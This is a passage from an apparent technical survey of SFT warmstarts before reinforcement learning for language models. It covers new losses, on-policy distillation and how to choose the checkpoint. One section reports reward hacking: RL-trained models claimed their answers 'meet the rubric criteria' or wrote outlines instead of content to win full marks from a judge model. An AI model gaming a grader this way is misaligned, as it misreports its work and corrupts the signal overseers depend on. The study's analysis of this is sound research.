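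With Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on maths problems after RL was 47.7% for *PriFT* and 42.7% for ordinary SFT. But ordinary SFT gave the higher pass@16, 70.2% against 67.6%, and its model gained far more from RL. These last two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary SFT had closed off solutions RL needed.

The advice may conflict because it comes from different data. In *Light-IF*, the unlikely tokens often introduced a habit of checking constraints, which the warmstart was meant to teach. In a set of maths solutions, many unlikely tokens may only reflect another writer's style. If so, no single rule for choosing tokens will suit every warmstart.

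### Softening the target

A developer could also add an entropy bonus to SFT so that the model keeps some probability on alternative outputs. Wang, Gu and colleagues show that this bonus pulls every prediction towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, including predictions of names and numbers that should stay certain. Their method, CurioSFT, instead pulls the model towards a flatter version of its own predictions.

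1. Keep a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher.
2. At each token, measure the entropy H of the teacher's prediction and choose an increase Δ = 0.5 × sigmoid(2(H − 1.2)). The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
3. Find the temperature between 1.1 and 1.5 that brings the teacher's entropy closest to H + Δ.
4. Add ½(log π_student − log π_teacher)² to the ordinary loss.

A nearly certain token with an entropy of 0.1 nats gets a target increase of 0.05, while one with an entropy of 2 nats gets 0.42. Changing the temperature keeps the candidates in the same order, so the teacher does not rank an implausible word above a plausible one.

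Wang, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO. After GRPO, the model averaged 58.7% on six maths benchmarks with CurioSFT, 53.7% with ordinary SFT and 47.3% with direct RL. On two other models, CurioSFT beat ordinary SFT by 2.3 and 2.0 points. Each training step took about 25% longer with CurioSFT.

They credit the gain to preserved exploration, but their own comparison of five losses gives that explanation little support.

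| Supervised loss | Entropy after SFT | Maths before RL | Maths after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |
| Proximal SFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |

DFT weights each token by the probability that the current model gives it. GEM had by far the highest entropy but ranked third once RL was finished, while Proximal SFT ranked second with almost the same entropy as ordinary SFT. Accuracy before RL predicts the final ranking much better than entropy does. Only the bottom two methods, which were 0.1 points apart, switched places. The new losses may therefore have helped mainly by producing better models before RL began.

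Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, derive a softened target from a form of RL that penalises distance from the starting model. They multiply the starting model's probability for the example's token by e^β, leave the other tokens' values unchanged, and rescale:

target(y*) = e^β p / (e^β p + 1 − p)

Here y* is the example's token and p is its probability under the starting model. The other tokens keep their original relative probabilities. As β grows, the target probability of y* approaches 1 and the method becomes ordinary SFT.

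The target is very close to that limit at the β values used in the experiments. The experiments used β = 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, and e²⁰ is about 485 million, so a token with a starting probability of one in a thousand gets a target above 0.99999. For Llama-3.1-8B they used β = 10, which gives the same token a target of 0.96. The softening therefore matters mainly for tokens to which the starting model gave almost no probability.

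The reported gains are still large. With GIFT followed by RL, the Qwen model averaged 59.6% on six maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for ordinary SFT followed by RL and 53.9% for RL alone. The corresponding Llama scores were 39.1%, 34.1% and 26.3%. Before RL, the Qwen model also solved more maths problems within eight attempts after GIFT than after ordinary SFT (63.2% against 58.0%), although the two Llama models scored almost the same. The formula softens most targets very little, so the benefit may come from ignoring a few extremely unlikely tokens, much as *PriFT* does on a larger scale. The ordinary SFT baseline ran for six epochs, and the Llama model began to overfit early, so a shorter warmstart might have closed part of the gap.

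### How the new losses fare in other researchers' tests

Several of these papers retested one another's methods. The table shows how much higher or lower average accuracy was after RL with each loss than with ordinary SFT, in percentage points. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two different starting models. The benchmarks differ between rows.

| Tested by | Their own loss | Proximal SFT | GEM | DFT |
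|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | +0.9, +1.2 | | | |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | +5.0 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | +4.5, +5.0 | +1.3, +1.4 | | −4.2, −2.8 |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | +1.6, +2.8 | +0.1, −0.5 | | −6.7, −8.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | +1.2, +2.1 | | −0.5, −3.0 | −0.6, −4.7 |
| Wang, Salzmann and colleagues | +6.7, +5.0 | | | +3.0, −3.0 |

Each new method performed best in the paper that introduced it. When other researchers tested them, Proximal SFT's results ranged from a clear gain to a slight loss, and GEM and DFT each helped in some tests and hurt in others. The new methods did not always protect general abilities either. On the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues found that Proximal SFT followed by RL averaged 33.4% on four general benchmarks, compared with 47.0% for ordinary SFT followed by RL.

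Some of this variation is expected, because each loss has settings that may need tuning for a new model. The main comparisons also used only one ordinary SFT checkpoint per model. They show that a changed loss can beat a particular warmstart, but not that it beats ordinary SFT stopped at the best point for RL.

### On-policy distillation

Unlike the losses above, on-policy distillation trains a student model on responses that the student itself generates. *OPD Before RL*, a study from New York University and Meta, compares this kind of warmstart with ordinary SFT and direct RL.

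Its tasks have no single correct answer, so a judge model scores each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For a HealthBench question about neck pain from phone use, one criterion adds 9 points for advice on posture and symptoms, another adds 6 for suggesting less texting, and a third subtracts 5 for failing to say when to seek professional help. If these were the only criteria, a response that gave the posture and symptom advice but didn't suggest less texting or say when to seek help would score (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27.

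The warmstart works as follows.

1. The student writes a response to a prompt without seeing the rubric.
2. The teacher receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's response. At each position, it gives probabilities for the next token.
3. Training adjusts the student to reduce Σₜ KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student), using the teacher's 256 most likely tokens at each position.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

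After this stage, the student goes through ordinary RL with the rubric score as its reward.

The method differs from SFT in two ways that could matter for exploration. First, the student gets guidance on text it generated itself, including its mistakes. Second, the target is a full distribution. If the teacher gives three continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the student assigns the same probabilities, which have an entropy of 0.90 nats. SFT would need many sampled continuations of each passage to approach the same distribution, but with four responses per prompt, most passages occur only once.

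### Distillation, ordinary SFT and direct RL compared

All the students were instruction-tuned. The Qwen students learned from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and the Llama student from a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher. The same teachers wrote the SFT examples, and they also saw the rubric while writing them. These are the scores on HealthBench questions held out from training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
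|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RL | 0.567 | 0.583 | 0.602 |
| SFT only | 0.527 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Distillation only | 0.495 | 0.582 | 0.501 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| Distillation, then RL | 0.632 | 0.673 | 0.634 |

The ordinary warmstart, using the same kind of examples for each model, helped both Qwen models but left the Llama model well below direct RL, so findings from one model family may not hold for another. Distillation followed by RL gave the best results for all three models. It also gave the best results for both Qwen models on two sets of science questions, ResearchQA and RubricHub Science, where SFT followed by RL again beat direct RL.

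The scores before RL were a poor guide. The 3-billion-parameter model scored lower after distillation than after SFT, yet finished higher.

The lead over direct RL can't be attributed to better exploration alone, because the distilled students had learned from a much larger model that could read the rubric, while the direct-RL models received only scores. The comparison with SFT is fairer because both warmstarts used the same teacher, although distillation used it far more, computing new teacher probabilities throughout training.

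### The effect of warmstart length

*OPD Before RL* ran RL from several checkpoints of each warmstart, which makes it especially relevant to early stopping. On held-out HealthBench questions, longer SFT led to lower scores after RL for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Later distillation checkpoints, however, still improved substantially during RL. This is the clearest support for the argument that changing the objective lets a model learn for longer without losing its capacity to improve.

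It also supports using a light warmstart, since these two models did better after RL when they had less SFT. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best SFT and distillation checkpoints reached similar scores, so choosing the right SFT checkpoint may recover much of the benefit of distillation on some models.

Another experiment suggests that better examples would not have improved the longer SFT runs. The researchers generated eight teacher responses to each HealthBench training prompt and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the four with the highest rubric scores, the four with the lowest, or four chosen at random. After 300 steps of RL, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring examples gave similar results, averaged over three runs. Distillation had the highest average. The SFT warmstart was far from light, since 680 steps at a batch size of 256 amount to nearly ten passes through the 18,000 responses.

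Distillation left the student with much higher token entropy than SFT did, even where the two methods produced similar scores before RL. But the earlier test with more varied SFT responses gives no sign that higher entropy alone would help.

### Reward hacking after the SFT warmstart

The two warmstarts also led to different behaviour in RL on RubricHub Science. Models trained by SFT and then RL increasingly engaged in reward hacking, earning high rewards by stating that their answers met the requirements rather than by meeting them.

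One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The judge gave full marks to a response that described the derivation, said that it was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." A response from the distillation route contained actual formulas but scored 0.648.

| At RL step 600 | SFT, then RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged for such claims | 75.2% | 1.7% |
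| Original score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after stricter grading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The researchers made the grading stricter by telling the same judge to ignore unsupported claims and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion. This cut the SFT route's score by more than half. The hacking also weakened the training signal, because in 41.2% of prompt groups all eight responses received full rubric credit.

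The SFT examples may have started this. The teacher that wrote them had the rubric and was told to maximise the score without mentioning it. Some of its answers may still have included remarks about their own completeness. SFT would have taught the student to copy these remarks, and RL would then have reinforced them. When the researchers asked the teacher simply for a complete answer, the student developed a different trick, writing instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" instead of giving the example. By RL step 896, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses, and stricter grading reduced the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

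The instruction to maximise the score was therefore not the only cause. The distillation teacher also saw the rubric, but its student never copied whole answers written with the rubric visible. A warmstart on answers from a teacher without the rubric would show whether the problem comes from SFT in general or from these examples. For now, the result is evidence only against fine-tuning on answers written to satisfy the grader that will later supply the reward.

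The gap is much smaller in the final benchmark scores. A different judge strictly graded every held-out response, and the SFT route scored 0.682 and 0.815 on RubricHub Science for the two Qwen models, compared with 0.735 and 0.829 for distillation. The fall to 0.404 came from responses sampled during training, so it does not measure how the two routes differ on new questions.

### What distillation costs

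On-policy distillation requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, so a service that returns only text is enough for SFT but not for this method. Matching probabilities is also simplest when the teacher and student use the same tokenizer, as the models in each pair here do.

The teacher must also process new student responses throughout the warmstart, while SFT can reuse a fixed set of examples. *OPD Before RL* does not measure whether the improvement justifies this extra computation. A smaller teacher may be enough. On HealthBench and RubricHub Science, most of the benefit of a larger teacher came from increasing its size from 3 to 14 billion parameters, and increasing it to 32 billion added less.

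Support from other work is still limited. *OPD Before RL* cites two concurrent studies, one of which included vision-language tasks, that found benefits from distillation before RL. Its own results cover only health and science questions, and the combination that performed best was the one the paper proposed.

Distillation would substantially change a recipe such as TARS, whose warmstart needed DeepSeek-R1 to write 4,000 responses once. The distillation version would have to run DeepSeek-R1, or another safe and capable teacher, on each new batch of the small model's responses. The teacher would also have to give useful guidance even when continuing a response that had begun badly.

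## Which measurements tell when to stop the warmstart

Whatever loss a warmstart uses, the developer has to choose which checkpoint to start RL from. The simplest rule is to train until SFT stops improving the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, recommends moving on when the loss flattens and token accuracy (how often the model's top prediction matches the example's next token) stops rising. In the guide's own run, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 and token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. According to the guide, SFT only needs to expose faults in the data or code cheaply and produce a model whose answers a grader can score.

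Both measures come from predicting the next token of a correct example, whereas in RL the model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search images, reports that checkpoints with lower loss often cropped images repeatedly or got stuck in loops while trying to recover. The researchers instead chose the checkpoint to start RL from by sampling responses to 20 held-out prompts. They measured how often the agent gave an answer, how often it pointed to a valid part of the image, how often it ran too long, and its average response length.

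### Why the most accurate checkpoint can be the wrong one

Many developers pick the checkpoint whose own answers are most accurate on held-out problems. But this accuracy mostly reflects what a model already does reliably, while RL works by reinforcing things the model does only sometimes. Developers also often score only the model's most likely answer, which gives no information about the spread of answers that RL will sample.

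Aphale and Liu tested the rule by changing only the length of SFT. They ran the same 400 steps of GRPO from five checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with three random seeds. The table gives averages over the seeds.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
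| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The most accurate checkpoint before RL came last on both later measures, though how much it lost is less certain. The longest SFT run trailed the shortest by 32.5 points at the peak, which is the best result from regular tests during RL with 20 samples per problem. The gap was 4.4 points in the final column, which uses 128 samples per problem. On that final measure, RL also lowered pass@10 for all five checkpoints.

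The second model in the experiment, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, behaved differently. Its four checkpoints ranked in the same order by pass@10 before and after RL, so picking the one with the highest pass@10 before RL would also have given the highest pass@10 afterward. The choice made little difference, however, because all four finished between 84.1% and 88.4%.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, a much larger comparison, also found the usual rule unreliable. It covers hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, trained with SFT and then GRPO and tested on seven maths benchmarks. High scores after SFT sometimes came from simpler or more uniform training data. Some models whose scores improved with SFT ended up substantially worse after RL than the same base model trained with RL alone. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k at large k predicted the results after RL better than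 SFT scores did, improving the rank correlation by up to 0.5.

Qiao and colleagues, however, found that data-analysis agents with higher scores before RL tended to score higher after it, even though they also repeated a few thousand examples for several epochs. Since similar procedures gave opposite results, a developer can't assume that the most accurate checkpoint is either the best or the worst.

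### Stopping when diversity peaks

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes choosing the checkpoint by its diversity. It reports that the SFT checkpoint with the highest accuracy often failed to give the best result after RL. The paper attributes this to "distributional forgetting", in which the model moves too far from the starting model's distribution. This can happen before ordinary overfitting, so a developer who watches only for overfitting would get no warning.

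Their rule is to stop when output diversity peaks, as measured by the highest token entropy or the lowest self-BLEU. In their maths experiments, checkpoints at peak diversity consistently gave better results after RL than checkpoints chosen for accuracy. This directly supports a light warmstart, because the experiments tested when to stop an ordinary SFT run by comparing results after RL.

However, entropy may fall from the first step if the examples are more predictable than the model's own writing. Entropy is then highest in the starting model, so stopping at the peak would mean skipping the warmstart, even if the model cannot yet produce the required format. Developers therefore have to check separately that the model has learned what the warmstart was meant to teach.

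Aphale and Liu's results allow a rough test of the rule on code. For the Qwen model, the checkpoint with the highest entropy had the highest peak during RL and came second in the final evaluation. For DeepSeek-Coder, the checkpoint with the highest entropy, 0.399 nats, finished last of the four. It was only 4.3 points behind the best, so following the rule would have done little harm.

### A loss that stops early on individual tokens

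Stopping the whole run at one point is crude, because by then a model may have memorised some parts of the examples and barely learned others. Li and colleagues' Adaptive Early-Stop Loss (AESL) reduces the training separately for each part. In outline, the loss is

L = − Σₜ w(pₜ, cₜ) log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token and cₜ is its average confidence over the tokens before that one. The weight w works at two levels, as Machine Heart's *SFT Scores Don’t Predict RL Potential* explains.

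1. At the token level, the weight falls as pₜ rises, so the model trains less on a token it already predicts confidently.
2. At the subsequence level, the weight falls when the model already matches the preceding text well, which leaves it freer to continue in its own way.

At p = 0.9, the push from ordinary SFT is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1. If each token were also weighted by 1 − p, for example, the push would be 0.01. This loss would still be lowest at p = 1, but training would take far longer to get near it.

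AESL's weighting is nearly the reverse of DFT's, which favours likely tokens. DFT did poorly in most tests by other researchers, which is at least consistent with the direction Li and colleagues chose.

Li and colleagues tested AESL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to Machine Heart, the AESL warmstart followed by RL had the highest average on maths benchmarks for all three models, ahead of direct RL and of ordinary SFT followed by RL. The lead held across different amounts and difficulties of warmstart data. As with the other new losses, independent tests would be more convincing. But Li and colleagues also report that AESL improved on ordinary SFT stopped at peak diversity, which is a fairer baseline than a single SFT checkpoint chosen without regard to RL.

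### Matching the examples to what the model will do in RL

Developers can also choose the wrong loss if they compare results before RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with a range of supervised losses, then ran identical RL from each. Several losses beat ordinary SFT before RL but lost the lead afterwards. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss with the best results before RL produced the worst model after RL. That loss trained only on tokens to which the model already gave a high probability.

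Pass@k at large k and majority-vote accuracy did not always preserve the ranking either. These measurements may therefore be less useful for comparing different losses than for comparing models trained with ordinary SFT, as *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* did.

Zhang and colleagues trace the reversals to the source of the examples. A teacher's solution may take a first step that the student could take too, then continue in a way the student almost never would. SFT makes the first step more likely, but in RL the student takes it and then goes somewhere else. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to such steps. The weight on token t is

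Gₜ = γᵀ⁻ᵗ × Πⱼ₌ₜ₊₁ᵀ [π(yⱼ) / π_teacher(yⱼ)]

where T is the length of the example, each probability depends on all the text before that token, and γ is a discount of 0.999 per remaining token. This is importance weighting, a standard way to adjust data from one distribution so that it better represents another.

Take an example with three tokens, A, B and C. After A, the teacher writes B with probability 0.9 and then C with probability 0.8. The student's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. Ignoring the discount, the weights are

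- for A, (0.3/0.9) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.083
- for B, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25
- for C, which has nothing after it, 1.

A gets about a twelfth of the weight it would get under ordinary SFT. This weight doesn't depend on A's own probability, so the student can still learn an unfamiliar step if it could plausibly finish the solution from there.

Multiplying hundreds of such ratios would make the weights very unstable, so Zhang and colleagues limit the logarithm of each ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3. With that limit, the weight on A is 0.85, but 100 consecutive tokens at the lower limit would give a weight of about 0.0003. In practice, a few unlikely words therefore barely change PEAR's weights, while long stretches that the student would not write change them substantially.

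Looking ahead in this way seems to matter. Weighting each token by its own ratio alone led to lower average maths accuracy after RL than ordinary SFT did for three of four models. PEAR raised that accuracy for all four, by 3 to 5 points. PEAR's gains were larger on logic puzzles. In the test below, the RL puzzles came from a different collection than the SFT puzzles.

| Starting model | Direct RL | SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
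|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

On these puzzles, even the ordinary warmstart was far better than none. Much of the largest maths gain may come from an unusually bad baseline. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 39% with PEAR and 14% with ordinary SFT, but with ordinary SFT it scored only 1% on AIME 2024.

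PEAR needs the teacher's token probabilities, though in one test those from another model in the same family worked nearly as well. It doesn't provide a rule for when to stop the warmstart. The main experiments trained with each loss for one epoch, and another checkpoint from the ordinary SFT run might have narrowed the gap with PEAR.

### Lost plasticity and how to restore it

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a checkpoint is still usable after too much SFT. They used EvoLM-4B, a model pretrained on data chosen to exclude the test questions, and compared a checkpoint from two epochs of SFT on maths problems with one from 32 epochs. They describe the 32-epoch checkpoint as having lost plasticity, meaning that RL could no longer improve it as much.

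| Starting point for RL | Token entropy | Average score before RL | Average score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.184 | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 0.024 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, then Rejuvenation | | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The average gives equal weight to maths and to other subjects. The more accurate SFT checkpoint again finished lower, but RL still improved it by nearly five points. Very low entropy reduced the gain from RL but did not prevent learning.

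Their remedy, rejuvenation, takes place between SFT and RL. It first averages the weights of the overtrained and pretrained models equally, then restores the pretrained values of the neurons that contribute most to overconfident predictions. The resulting model scored worst before RL and best after it. Averaging alone accounted for most of the recovery, reaching 17.0.

For the two-epoch checkpoint, the remedy raised the overall average from 17.0 to 17.6 but lowered the maths average from 20.0 to 18.9. The differences were much smaller on Qwen3-8B, which was trained to use tools in customer-service tasks. The moderately trained, overtrained and rejuvenated models averaged 53.8, 52.5 and 53.9 after RL.

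Aphale and Liu had less success with repairs. When they added a penalty for drifting from the reference model during RL, peak pass@10 from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint was 46.1%, compared with 52.7% without the penalty. They tested only one penalty strength with one seed. Averaging the weights may have worked better because it undoes part of the SFT before RL begins, whereas the penalty acts during RL.

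The two studies also point to different causes. In Aphale and Liu's overtrained Qwen model, pass@1 fell to 2% by step 200 of RL. At that rate, about 85% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one and give GRPO no signal. Liu and colleagues found that their overtrained model had larger gradients than the moderately trained one throughout RL, yet its weights moved less. Overtraining can apparently harm RL in more than one way, so a measurement that detects one kind of damage may miss another.

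### Whether 0.18 nats is a useful threshold

Aphale and Liu turned their results into a two-stage check. The first stage flags a checkpoint as high risk if its entropy before RL is below 0.18 nats. The second flags a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150 of RL. Stopping at step 150 saves 62.5% of a 400-step run. In their ICML 2026 workshop paper, Aphale and Liu treat low entropy before RL as a warning, but in their workshop slides they advise rejecting the checkpoint.

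The first threshold misclassified even some of the Qwen results used to set it. The entropy figures below come from one seed, and the peaks are averages over three seeds.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Fall in entropy by step 150 | Stages that flag it | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | Neither | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | First only | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Both | 67.1% |
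| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | Neither | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Both | 48.1% |

The check flags the worst checkpoint, but the second worst passes at both stages. The check also flags the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which had the best pass@10 after RL. According to the slides, the check selected that checkpoint and so raised pass@10 from 55.3% to 64.3%, but a developer who followed the threshold would have rejected it. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest entropy would have meant using the one-epoch checkpoint, which reached 59.7%, about half the gain.

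Across the 15 Qwen runs, entropy before RL had a rank correlation of 0.69 with peak pass@10. But only the length of SFT varied, so anything that changes steadily with length would correlate with the outcome. The number of epochs alone perfectly predicts the ranking of the five average peaks. The experiment is good evidence that long SFT hurt this model, but weaker evidence that entropy gives a developer new information.

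On DeepSeek-Coder, none of the four checkpoints had an average entropy below 0.18. The 5.8-epoch checkpoint averaged 0.185, but given the reported spread, at least one of its three seeds must have been below 0.18. RL from that checkpoint improved pass@10 by two points on average.

In other studies, RL worked from lower starting entropy. The warmstarted models in *Plan Before Search* began RL at 0.12 to 0.28 nats, and those given the small model's examples trained successfully. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* improved from a starting entropy of about 0.15 at its lowest sampling temperature, though less than at higher ones. Liu and colleagues' overtrained model improved even from an entropy of 0.024. Shen's vision-language study reported that the first stage controlled the entropy regime but not the outcome.

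These figures are not strictly comparable, because Aphale and Liu measure only at the first token of the response. A model that has learned a fixed opening will put almost all its probability on one token there, however much its output varies later. This is another reason not to reuse the cutoff in other projects, and Aphale and Liu themselves say that its exact value applies only to their Qwen model.

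They claim that the ordering is general, with lower entropy leading to worse results, but two models contradict this. DeepSeek-Coder's highest-entropy checkpoint finished last, and their label-smoothed model did badly in RL despite its higher entropy. The label-smoothed model also had the highest pass@1 of any run before RL (60.0%), so neither entropy nor pass@1 would have predicted its poor result. A sharp fall in entropy between checkpoints of the same SFT run is a reason for caution, but a fixed entropy threshold is not a safe basis for rejecting a checkpoint.

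### A procedure for choosing the checkpoint

Each measurement fails in some cases, so the evidence best supports using measurements that take little compute to discard poor checkpoints, then short RL runs to choose among the rest.

1. Save several checkpoints during SFT, with more of them early on, and keep the starting model as a candidate.
2. Sample 16 responses to each of about 200 RL prompts from every candidate, at the temperature planned for RL. Discard candidates that often break the required format, repeat themselves or run out of space.
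3. From the same samples, calculate token entropy, pass@k and the share of prompts on which the rewards differ. Be wary of a checkpoint where these have dropped well below earlier values, even if its accuracy has risen.
4. Run the same short RL stage from two or three of the remaining candidates, such as the most accurate and the most diverse. Include the starting model if it can produce the format.
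5. Compare the trials on held-out prompts, using both pass@1 and pass@k, and continue the best one.

For five candidates, the sampling comes to 16,000 responses, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated in 31 of its 10,400 RL steps.

Several experiments support the first step by showing that the choice of checkpoint can change the result after RL. *HaPRL* uses a check similar to the second step, but the benefit of discarding checkpoints this way is an inference. The numbers of prompts and samples are only suggestions.

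The third step has partial support. Li and colleagues tested diversity as a stopping rule in maths, and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* tested pass@k as a predictor across many models. Combining the two measures, and taking them on the RL prompts, is an inference from how GRPO learns. The share of prompts whose sampled answers receive different rewards is the most direct estimate of GRPO's starting signal, and a better guide than the best-of-8 reward used for TARS. But a good starting signal can disappear, as with Aphale and Liu's worst checkpoint, which began RL with a pass@1 well above their 8.3% threshold.

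Short RL trials can detect such a decline. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, the longer-trained checkpoints were already behind at the first evaluation, after 50 of the 400 steps. Entropy at step 10 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the eventual peak, higher than that of any measurement taken before RL. Three 50-step trials would have used less than half the steps of one full run. The idea of choosing a checkpoint this way is still an inference from these curves, and 50 steps will not always be enough. In *Plan Before Search*, direct RL on Qwen3-4B-Base looked normal for about 50 steps before it collapsed.

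Liu and colleagues report that developers often already launch RL from several checkpoints, and warn that the outcome can depend on the RL settings and on chance. If two trials end with similar results, running a second seed for each is a better use of computation than testing more closely spaced SFT checkpoints. The runner-up is worth keeping in case the chosen run fails later.

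## Whether diversity at the start survives reinforcement learning

A short RL trial can show which checkpoint is ahead early, but not whether its lead will last. RL keeps changing the model long after the warmstart ends, and may remove any variety the warmstart preserved. If so, a developer gains little by choosing the checkpoint with the most varied outputs.

### Three warmstarts that finished level

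Shen compared three warmstarts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The teacher for all three was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. One warmstart used on-policy distillation. The other two used 100 steps of ordinary SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, one with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before each question) and one without. Each resulting model then went through closely matched GRPO training with groups of five rollouts.

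| Warmstart | Token entropy during RL (nats) | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 0.10–0.16 early, 0.067–0.11 late | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| SFT with system prompt | 0.015–0.04 | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| SFT without system prompt | 0.015–0.04 | 72.4% | 73.5% |

Before RL, the distilled model led the two SFT models by 5.2 and 2.0 points, although only the larger lead is statistically clear. After RL, all three models were within 1.1 points of each other, and their best single-attempt scores during training were between 53% and 54%. The gap closed mostly because the SFT models improved, since the distilled model lost only one point.

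The entropy gap lasted much longer than the gap in pass@16, so the final models may still have differed in how they solved problems. Rath and colleagues found that equal pass@k doesn't imply equal variety.

Shen also tested the length of SFT, using a different set of visual maths questions called MathVista. The starting model scored 68.6%. After 200 steps of SFT without the system prompt it scored 59.1%, but after 100 steps it scored 70.7%. This is good evidence that stopping early can protect existing skills. However, Shen measured these scores before RL and reports no RL run from the 200-step model, so RL might have repaired the damage. RL did repair most of a smaller loss, raising the model that had SFT with the system prompt from 65.7% to 68.3%.

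The study covers one training task and one teacher, with no repeated training seeds. Distillation used all 2,101 training problems, while SFT used only the 807 that the teacher had solved within four attempts. The higher entropy after distillation could therefore come from the harder problems rather than the method.

Other warmstarts that scored similarly before RL have led to different results after it. *Don't Mask the Environment* compared ordinary SFT on a terminal agent's actions with SFT that also trained the agent to predict the terminal's output. At 4 billion parameters, the two models began GRPO with similar reward and entropy, but the model trained to predict output finished with higher reward and entropy. At 8 billion parameters, the rewards converged while the entropy gap remained, much as in Shen's study.

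### How reinforcement learning narrows a model's output

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so each method of solving a problem gets credit in proportion to how often the model sampled it. Suppose that in a group of eight, five rollouts succeed by algebra, one succeeds by trial and error, and two fail. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.58, which gives algebra a total of 2.89 and trial and error 0.58, so the update reinforces the more common method more strongly.

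Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, describe the same effect for an average update. In their simplified model, the score that determines how often the model takes a route changes in proportion to

q × (μ − μ̄)

where q is how often the model takes the route, μ is how often the route succeeds, and μ̄ is the model's overall success rate. Say a model takes route A half the time and route B a tenth of the time. Both always succeed, and everything else fails, so μ̄ is 0.6. A's score rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and B's in proportion to only 0.04. One update with a step size of 1 raises A's probability from 50% to 59% and leaves B's at about 10%. Later updates push B below 10%, although it never fails.

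Chance adds to the effect, because a rare route seldom appears in a group. If the model takes a route 1% of the time and succeeds half the time it does, only 4% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success by that route.

SFT narrows a model towards its training examples, and RL then narrows it towards the successful approaches it already uses most. A more varied start gives RL more approaches to reinforce, but RL still tends to favour the common ones.

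### Counting the lost solutions

Zhou and Li measured this loss directly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, such as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 = 24. A program can list every valid solution, so they could calculate coverage, the share of those solutions that appeared in 320 samples per puzzle. They trained a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and an instruction-tuned version with GRPO. PPO is an RL method that uses a learned value estimate where GRPO uses the group average.

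| Run and checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before RL | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

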